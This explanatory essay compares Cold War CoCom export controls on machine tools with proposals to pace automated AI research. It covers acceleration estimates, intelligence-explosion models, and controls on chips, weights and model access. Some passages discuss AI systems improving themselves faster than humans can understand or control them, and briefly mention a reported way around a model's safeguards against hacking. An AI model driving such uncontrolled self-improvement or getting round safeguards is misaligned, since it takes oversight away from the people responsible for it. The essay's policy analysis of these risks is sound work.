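# Limiting the use of AI to build AI: lessons from export controls on machine tools

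## Machine tools, CoCom and AI that does AI research

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal parts. From about 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced machine tools to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom, because a machine that makes car parts can often make parts for missiles and submarines too. In 2026, AI raises a similar problem. AI models do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI models, and some of the people who build them want governments to be able to limit that use. The decades of machine-tool controls provide some evidence of how well such a limit might work.

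### The machines that make machines

A lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter to make round parts such as shafts and bolts. A milling machine spins the cutter instead, to carve flat faces, slots and hollows. A grinder removes the last few hundredths of a millimetre with an abrasive wheel. For most of the history of these machines, machinists steered them by hand. Around 1950, engineers developed numerical control, which replaced the handwheels with motors that follow a list of coordinates, stored at first on punched tape and later in a computer.

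Each independent direction of movement is an axis. Three axes (left and right, forward and back, up and down) are enough for many parts. Two more axes tilt and turn the cutter or the part. The number of axes a machine can move at once limits the shapes it can cut. The blade of a ship's propeller twists along its length, so the cutter has to change its angle continuously as it travels, which usually requires five axes moving together. A simpler machine can approximate the same blade in many passes, with more handwork and less accuracy.

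Industry calls machine tools "mother machines", or the machines that make machines. Nearly every manufactured object, including machine tools themselves, comes from a machine tool or from equipment whose parts a machine tool cut. An accurate machine tool can make accurate parts for other machine tools. Around 1800, the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut unusually regular screws, which could then guide the cutters of better lathes. A country with good machine tools is therefore well placed to make better ones, though its engineers still have to design them.

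### CoCom

CoCom was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe its founding in 1949 as an American response to a Soviet Union that had just acquired nuclear weapons. It lasted 45 years and grew to 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and, near the end, Australia.

CoCom was not based on a treaty or any other binding agreement. The members' delegates met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell freely to communist states. Exceptions needed the other members' consent. Each government then applied the lists through its own export laws, so a German manufacturer asked Bonn for a licence and a Japanese one asked Tokyo. Galeev and Sastry note that only the United States also controlled re-exports, the resale of a restricted item from one foreign country to another.

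The lists covered far more than machine tools. Computers were a constant concern, and the early lists even included typewriters. But the breach that caused the greatest scandal involved machine tools. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with restricted numerical-control equipment. Galeev and Sastry attribute quieter Soviet submarines to this equipment.

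### What AI research consists of

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until it produces useful output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Training and running a model both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the operations they perform. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of them.

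Improving an AI model is largely experimental work. Someone has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the test on a cluster of chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes much of this as painstaking work in which researchers adjust training settings, run thousands of tests and compare what the resulting models produce. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, divides the abilities involved into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Automated AI research means AI systems doing this work, and it ranges from models that only write code to a researcher's order to models that also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

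OpenAI has named two such degrees and given a date for each. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

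### How much of the work AI does now

In 2026 the software developer Simon Willison said that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, a coding agent built on its model Claude. Research involves more than writing code, and IFP cites Anthropic's own findings over eight months, which suggest that the company's models rapidly became proficient at open-ended tasks from the work of its technical staff. These tasks come without a clear specification, and the model has to come up with several approaches and choose among them.

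OpenAI's figures show that its agents are much better at some AI research tasks than others. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at about three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

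METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides an outside measure called the 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

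In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons on METR's chart were doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

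The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times contain a systematic error, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

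The larger doubt is whether success on benchmark tasks carries over to research. METR's update included some work that calls for judgement, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. But IFP describes an open-ended AI safety study in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test their own hypotheses. They improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. This was a single project, however, and its result could be measured at the end.

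Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the strongest case for this doubt. He compared benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google recorded on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied a task length 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but a gap that large is hard to explain away. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work.

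### Whether progress has sped up

AI could do a large share of the research without making progress much faster if something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, is the bottleneck. The most direct evidence comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data, compute and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The team tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

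Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check the whole case, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

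How much of the change is due to AI is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use to try out ideas. He borrows a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, times research compute raised to the power 0.45. Under that formula, doubling effective labour alone multiplies progress by only about 1.46, and doubling progress requires doubling research compute too. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and once Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the change drops below half. He concludes that limits on research compute look more attractive.

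Benchmarks of public models give weaker signs of a speed-up. According to IFP, independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch AI has found acceleration on three measures, but it was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training works best. One explanation for the disagreement is that companies have stronger models than they release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone can be read as showing a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading.

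Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their revised forecast relies on METR's estimate, so it is not independent evidence.

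A real speed-up at Anthropic on tasks with checkable answers seems likely. It is much less certain how large the speed-up is and whether it extends to other companies or to messier work.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, before METR's assessment, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a tally in which the signers made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

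The signers warned that automated research might advance AI capabilities faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary, and did not call for a slowdown now.

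IFP complained that "pacing" could cover many different policies. Here it means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research, usually once a stated threshold is crossed. Some critics wanted the letter to go further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought it understated the danger. Others objected to any groundwork for an international agreement, which they saw as a step towards tyranny.

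### The comparison and its main weakness

Machine tools and AI models are both general tools that help to make their own successors, as when a factory uses a grinder to build a better grinder or a company uses a model to train a better one. Both also have civilian and military uses that are hard to separate. The machine that shapes a propeller for a cargo ship can shape one for a submarine, and a model that is good at writing software tends to be good at finding ways to break into it. A government that wants to restrain the dangerous uses of either tool therefore has to decide what to do about the large amount of ordinary, valuable work it also does.

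The two cases differ in where the restricted activity takes place. CoCom restricted sales abroad. A Soviet shipyard that wanted a Western machine needed a Western seller, and the machine had to cross a border, so officials could demand a licence. Most automated AI research happens inside the companies that own the models. When Claude writes code for the next Claude, Anthropic makes the tool, uses it and benefits most from it, and nothing is sold or shipped. A limit on that work would have to govern what a company does with its own product at home. CoCom never tried to do that, and a Western manufacturer could use its best machine tools to build better ones as fast as it liked.

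## Deciding what the limit is meant to achieve

People who want to limit the use of AI in AI research have different goals. Some want to deny a rival a capability altogether, and some would settle for delaying the rival. Others only want to keep the capability from developers with weak safeguards. Still others want everyone to slow down, including their own companies.

Each aim needs its own rules. A policy of denial fails with the first serious leak. A policy of delay can survive leaks that come late or stay small, and officials can lift controls on items as they age. Under a rule about safeguards, officials have to assess how a developer works, whatever its nationality, so a careful Chinese company could pass where a careless American one would fail. A general slowdown requires a government to restrain its own most successful companies, which will want proof that competitors abroad are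 slowing too.

### What CoCom was for

In the 1970s Americans disagreed about the purpose of their own export controls. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described the main positions. One camp wanted to refuse the communist states help wherever possible. Another thought strict controls were unworkable, because other countries sold much of the same technology, and preferred to stay ahead through research. A third group, between these two, broadly accepted the existing system and saw its purpose as preserving the West's military lead. This group assumed that a communist state could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, and thought the controls worked if they delayed a purchase or made it difficult and costly.

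This middle position best fits CoCom's treatment of machine tools. Its members could agree to exceptions, and OTA notes that Western governments had relaxed the rules on advanced machine tools in the years before 1979. Soviet imports of these tools then rose. Strict denial would have ruled out both the exceptions and the relaxation. CoCom did not pursue the other two aims, since it classified buyers by bloc and put no limit on its own members.

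### What the AI proposals are for

Several proposals for AI also aim to delay competitors. IFP wants tighter controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them. It also wants the government to help companies resist distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. These measures are meant to extend the American lead, giving the United States more time and leverage. IFP's proposed security guidelines for protecting model weights from theft are closer to denial, because the guidelines fail if even one copy is stolen.

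OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something between a safeguards rule and a general slowdown. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that each company would adopt "common limits" based on measurements of its models, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A company that reached the milestone early could presumably go ahead while others waited, so the scheme would most slow the companies with the weakest oversight. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures.

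Other proposals would slow everyone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little or no human help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies move compute out of capabilities research. In its example, that research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

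Some proposals serve more than one aim. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider requiring adequate safety measures before a company continues development. It also suggests limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. The first measure would restrict developers with weak safeguards, and the second would restrict careful developers too. The group behind the paper includes Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper also warns that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

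Delaying a rival can make a general slowdown easier. A country whose companies are a year ahead can slow them down for some months without losing the lead, which is one reason to combine chip controls with pacing. But the two aims can conflict. Chan and colleagues warn that very fast progress could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expect this might threaten to act first. A country targeted by chip controls may also distrust an invitation to slow down together.

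### Pacing as an if-then rule

The July letter left "pacing" undefined, and IFP offers a conditional definition. Someone first has to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set thresholds for them. If research crosses a threshold, companies get incentives to move chips and staff out of the risky activities. Those resources could go into spreading existing AI, by running models for customers and building new applications, or into research that makes further automation safer, by improving the models or making society more resilient to what they can do.

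This definition does not cap the overall speed of progress. IFP says that paced research might still improve AI much faster than today. For scale, it points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that brought a marked jump in hacking ability. Pacing might prevent jumps of that size from happening every day. IFP does not argue that automation already justifies such a shift, but it wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work out the thresholds and the response in advance.

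IFP also sets five criteria for policies adopted in the meantime. They should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

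A conditional limit, one that applies only once a threshold is reached, is easier to agree on. Much of the disagreement over pacing comes from different predictions about how much AI will speed up research. Someone who expects little acceleration can accept the limit because they believe nobody will ever reach the threshold.

The difficulty is deciding when the condition is met. One example is Anthropic's own threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Yet in a safety document dated one day earlier, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because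 one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A law would have to specify whether the threshold applies to a single model or to the direction of a company's research.

### How far machine tools could multiply

The value of a delay depends partly on what a follower can do with one good machine. If a factory could use an imported grinder to make ten more of the same quality, a single leak would eventually undo the control.

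The Soviet Union could make ordinary machine tools in large numbers. Goble (2021) says that Soviet factories made 34% of the country's machine tools in 1930 and 91% by 1937. In *Machine Tool and Tool Industry*, Kudinov (1974), an official at a Soviet machine-building ministry, put the stock at more than 3.3 million metal-cutting machines. OTA judged that conventional Soviet lathes, drills and grinders did not differ much from Western ones, though the Western machines were often faster, more accurate or more durable.

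Precision was harder to reproduce. A machine with slightly crooked guides tends to cut the same error into the parts it makes, so a factory cannot get better machines just by making more of them. Kudinov says Soviet industry had to build families of unique "master" machines to make the basic parts of precision equipment, as well as special plants with the right climate. He also thought no country could make the full range of machine tools at the highest level. OTA reports that, after long effort, the Soviet Union still had great difficulty copying Western technology for gear-cutting and grinding, which finish many of the critical parts of other machines.

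Controllers were another obstacle, because weak electronics had left the Soviet Union behind in numerical control during the 1960s. Soviet output of numerically controlled machines then rose from 200 in 1968 to about 2,500 in 1971, more than the United States made. OTA attributes this growth to Western assistance, including agreements with firms in Japan, France and West Germany. It found no sign that Soviet engineers had improved on the more flexible computer controls that followed.

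A copied machine also needs good components. According to *Machine Tools* (Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg, 2020), fewer companies dominate the supply of some components, such as motion controllers and motors, than build the machines. The Japanese company FANUC had half the world market for numerical control by 1982. A country could learn to cast and grind the frame of an advanced machine and still have to import its controller.

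Copying a design also took skill. Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg describe Chinese factories that tried to make Soviet industrial products. Those with only blueprints failed more often than those that copied the whole production process with the help of Soviet technicians. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with Western designs. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) explains that Soviet engineers could study an imported machine and see what its designers had done, but were poorly prepared to develop the design further because they had not designed it themselves.

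Copying was also slow. Soviet engineers seldom began work on a domestic version until the import was running in at least one factory, generally two to seven years after the first expression of interest. By then the Western manufacturer might have a better model.

Mikhail Gorbachev's modernisation programme in the late 1980s tried to speed up the whole cycle, which took years to complete. The CIA's *The Soviet Machine-Building Complex* (1988) says that civilian machine builders got first claim on their own output so that they could re-equip their factories. But they had to raise production sharply while taking down old lines to make room for new ones. Output in 1987 was no better than in 1986, new equipment was only slightly more advanced than existing models, and the factories were short of the machines they needed for retooling.

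This dependence continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 2023 Russia's arms industry still relied heavily on industrial equipment from countries including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, according to *Lagging Production of Machine Tools and Parts Plagues Russian Military-Industrial Complex* (Luzin, 2023).

### How far AI models can multiply

Copying an AI model avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The weights are a file that can be copied exactly at almost no cost, although the compute needed to run the copy is scarce.

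Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce one company's chips could support. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one AI research benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a top human researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. On the same assumption, a thief who had the model's weights but only a thousandth of the chips could run the equivalent of about 20,000 researchers.

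The larger difference from machine tools is that a model capable of AI research can help design its successor. Soviet engineers who took apart a Western grinder did not gain its designers' experience by doing so. But a capable research model has some of its designers' skill, and someone who steals it can use it to develop the next model. The thief would still lack the rest of the company's know-how and would probably have fewer chips for experiments.

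The cycle is also much shorter. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use improved AI software in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. They accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, such as better chips running better chip-design software. AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it can do itself.

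### What a year's delay is worth

The faster AI capability grows, the larger the lead that a given delay creates. If capability doubles every T months and a follower has what the leader had d months ago, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(d/T).

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The table compares that with a doubling time of five years, a figure invented to represent a slow-moving technology such as machine tools. All the results are illustrative.

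| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage after a 12-month delay | Leader's advantage after a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 1.8 times |
| 5 years | about 1.15 times | about 1.04 times |

At the fast doubling rate, a follower a year behind is limited to tasks of about an hour when the leader's models can handle ten-hour tasks. If a leak then cuts the delay to three months, most of the leader's advantage disappears. At the slow rate, the follower was never far behind, so the leak changes little. Both a year's delay and a failure to maintain it can therefore matter far more in AI than they did in machine tools.

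The calculation depends on three assumptions, the first of which is steady growth. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a 12-month delay would put the follower behind by a factor of about 100. If the leader stopped improving, the follower would catch up within a year.

It also assumes that the follower makes no progress of its own. A country with good researchers may trail by less than the controls are meant to ensure, so it would also gain less from a leak.

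Finally, the calculation treats task length as a measure of capability, but Fithian's analysis implies that a model that handles tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as capable. The real gap could be much smaller than tenfold in work whose results are hard to check, where Epoch AI is unsure whether there is any speed-up.

The result changes again if compute is the bottleneck. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines two trends. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Together they double "effective compute" roughly every 3.7 months, close to METR's doubling time for task length.

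A leak can transfer software but not chips, so splitting the growth in this way shows how much of a lead would survive one. A follower 12 months behind on both trends has a disadvantage of about 3.3 times in chips and 2.8 times in software, or 9.3 times overall. If stolen weights and research notes cut the software delay to three months, the software gap would fall to about 1.3 times, but the follower would still trail by about 4.3 times overall. If the chip delay also fell to three months, the overall gap would be only 1.7 times. The inputs are rough, and the figure for algorithms could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. But if compute is the bottleneck, controls on chips preserve much of a lead even after the software leaks.

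### Whether progress could run away

Delay would be much more valuable if each advance in AI sped up the next. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better AI systems would amount to a larger and more skilled research workforce, which would produce still better systems.

A feedback loop alone does not guarantee that each doubling of AI capability will take less time than the last. In Lermen's simplest model, the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability, so growth is exponential, which is fast, but the doubling time stays constant. For the doubling time to shrink, each improvement has to speed up research more than it slows it down by using up the easier ideas.

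Chan and colleagues express the balance with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. They assume that if AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, as in Lermen's model, and gradually falls if r is below 1.

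An analysis of past progress in three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages from that analysis, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

Those estimates are weak support for such a dramatic result. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends well below 1. The analysis used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. It also covered a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains it attributes to researchers may have come from more chips. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases them in the opposite direction. Economists have tested equations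 of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question.

Even with a favourable r, other things could slow the loop. If experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers can already learn a good deal from small experiments, but it is unclear how far that will remain true. Internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028, though models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers. A large training run can take three months or more, however capable the researchers are. Some tasks may also resist automation. IFP therefore thinks full automation might only keep AI progress on its current trend.

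METR's work at Anthropic strengthens the case for acceleration up to a point. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but raises his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately. Progress roughly doubled in speed without compute getting in the way, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still appear a little later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable". Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors, so he is not an opponent of the theory.

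Further acceleration therefore looks likely, while a runaway is possible but poorly supported. The difference matters for any policy of delay. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, a follower who repeats the leader's path 12 months later would trail by a factor of about 13 at the end of the first year, and by more than 100 five months later. If r were below 1, the same 12-month delay would matter less over time. In a runaway, stolen weights would help a follower far more near the end than at the start, provided it had the compute to use them.

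## Choosing what to control: products, tools, know-how, chips, weights or research

Once a government knows what a limit is for, it has to decide what the limit should cover. With machine tools, it could restrict the parts the machines make, the machines themselves, or the knowledge of how to design and build them. In the 1970s, American export officials spent much of their effort on finished products. A panel of executives and government officials told the Pentagon that this was the wrong priority.

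### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually known as the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the panel. Its main conclusion was that know-how matters far more than products. A country that learns how to design and make jet engines, instead of just buying them, can go on making them and use what it has learned to develop better ones. The panel called the release of know-how an irreversible decision, because a seller can stop delivering engines but cannot take back what the buyer has learned.

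The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came first, and trade exhibits came last. In general, the more actively the seller teaches, the more the buyer learns. A licence with extensive teaching came second, for example, while one that grants only the legal right to make a product came thirteenth. The panel also thought that engineers rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a finished product apart.

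The panel admitted that its ranking was arbitrary. The ranking still fits the Soviet machine-tool record fairly well, because agreements with foreign firms helped Soviet industry more than copying imported machines did.

Some manufacturing equipment also deserved strict control. Suppose a factory has all the ordinary machines it needs to make a missile part, but lacks one unusual machine. That machine is keystone equipment, because it completes the production line and lets the factory make full use of the rest. The panel ranked processing equipment sixth of the 17 when it came with know-how, and eleventh when it didn't. Selling the machine alone may teach the buyer little, but it lets the buyer start producing the part, which may be all the buyer wants.

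The panel judged that computer-controlled equipment is often keystone equipment. It is fast and precise, and it can switch between products and make one-off parts. It also gives the buyer a base for developing new production skills. A shipyard may already have the metal, cranes and hand tools to make a submarine propeller, and lack only a computer-controlled machine that can cut the blades accurately.

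The panel's advice on what to sell depended on the kind of advance. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that accumulate with practice. When both countries are on the same evolutionary track, the gap between them narrows whatever officials do, because the follower makes its own improvements and learns what has become common knowledge. In that case, the panel said, officials should compare what the buyer would gain now with what it would eventually have anyway, and can approve the sale once the difference is small.

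A revolutionary advance is a jump based on a new concept. It is easier to protect because few people understand it at first. The panel wanted officials to refuse any transfer of its key elements. The panel also warned that selling a large set of evolutionary improvements too early can give the buyer an equally large jump.

The panel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips, but not machine tools. Its members believed that studying more industries would not change their findings. But machine tools are an awkward case because they are both finished products and manufacturing equipment. An official who remembered only that know-how matters more than products might have approved the equipment that Toshiba and Kongsberg sold to the Soviet Union. Asking whether the equipment would complete a production line would have given that official a good reason to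 refuse. Most members of the panel's subcommittees also worked for companies that sold high-technology products, so looser controls on products suited their employers.

### Finding the keystone in AI

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) compared general-purpose AI software to a "machinist shop" that makes specialised tools. At the time, each of those tools served one narrow purpose, and companies released most of the general-purpose software for free. Flynn thought export controls on this software would fail to stop its spread and would damage American research.

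That comparison is now partly out of date. A frontier model is a general tool that can also do much of the machinist's work. The companies with the best models keep their weights private, so there is more to control than in 2020.

A government could try to control chips, weights, access to a running model, algorithms, or research itself. The most important one to control depends on what the other side already has. A company with a huge data centre and a mediocre model mainly needs better weights, while a thief who has stolen a frontier model's weights mainly needs chips. A government that faces both of them has to control both weights and chips.

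### Chips

A limit on chips restricts how large a model someone can train and how many copies they can run. Chips are also easier to see than the other things that could be controlled. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. People can't copy a chip as they can a file, so they have to buy each one from a seller.

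Chip controls work better against training AI models than against running them. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run it. A handful of smuggled chips is therefore almost useless for training a competing model, but someone who has stolen a trained model could use them to run a small automated workforce.

The controls also weaken as algorithms improve. Estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, a developer two years from now could train an equally capable one in the same time with about 1,100 chips at the low rate, or three at the high rate. This defeats a policy meant to deny a capability permanently, but does less harm to one meant to delay it, because the leader's models will have improved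 too.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a near-frontier model under American chip controls, which makes it a useful test of them. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while a Meta model that performed no better took 30.8 million hours on superior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Its chief executive said that the company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, never money. The controls seem to have hurt DeepSeek without keeping it far from the frontier.

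A chip ban can also encourage a rival to make its own. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's TaihuLight supercomputer, its builders used a Chinese design instead, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. Flynn therefore wanted controls on chip-making equipment before any broad controls on chips.

### Weights and access to a running model

A control on weights stops other people from running a model on their own chips. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so officials have very little to inspect. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different chips. Barnett points out that a company could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove that it had.

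A control on weights may last only until the weights are first stolen or published. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The control may become irrelevant sooner if a competitor trains an equally good model.

The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule added model weights to the US export control list. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security). Tech Policy Press describes the entry for weights as unenforced.

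Access to a model over the internet is easier to take back, because the weights stay on the provider's computers and the provider can see what customers ask and cut them off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used this to impose the fastest AI control so far. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees.

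Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The government had issued the order because of a reported way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, and the dispute did not concern automated research. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government partly relaxed the order on 26 June and lifted it less than three weeks after issuing it.

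Restricting access to a model does not take back what customers have already learned from it, and a competitor may already have used its answers to train another model (distillation). The restriction also loses its value once another provider offers a comparable model. It can exclude useful people too, and Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

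For limiting AI research, the biggest gap is a company's own use of its models. The June order applied only to foreigners, so it did not forbid Anthropic's American engineers from using Mythos to build its successor.

### Algorithms and the research behind them

Algorithms are the closest thing in AI to the manufacturing know-how that the Bucy panel discussed. Once a researcher publishes a method or takes it to a competitor, nobody can take it back. The panel thought manufacturing know-how was unlikely to leak by accident, because it consisted of so much hard-won detail. Some AI know-how is similarly detailed, such as knowing which of a hundred plausible ideas have already failed, but a successful algorithm may take only a few lines of code.

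Companies have commercial reasons to keep their know-how secret, but those reasons may not be enough. In three of the four industries the Bucy panel studied, some companies had sold know-how that their competitors considered proprietary.

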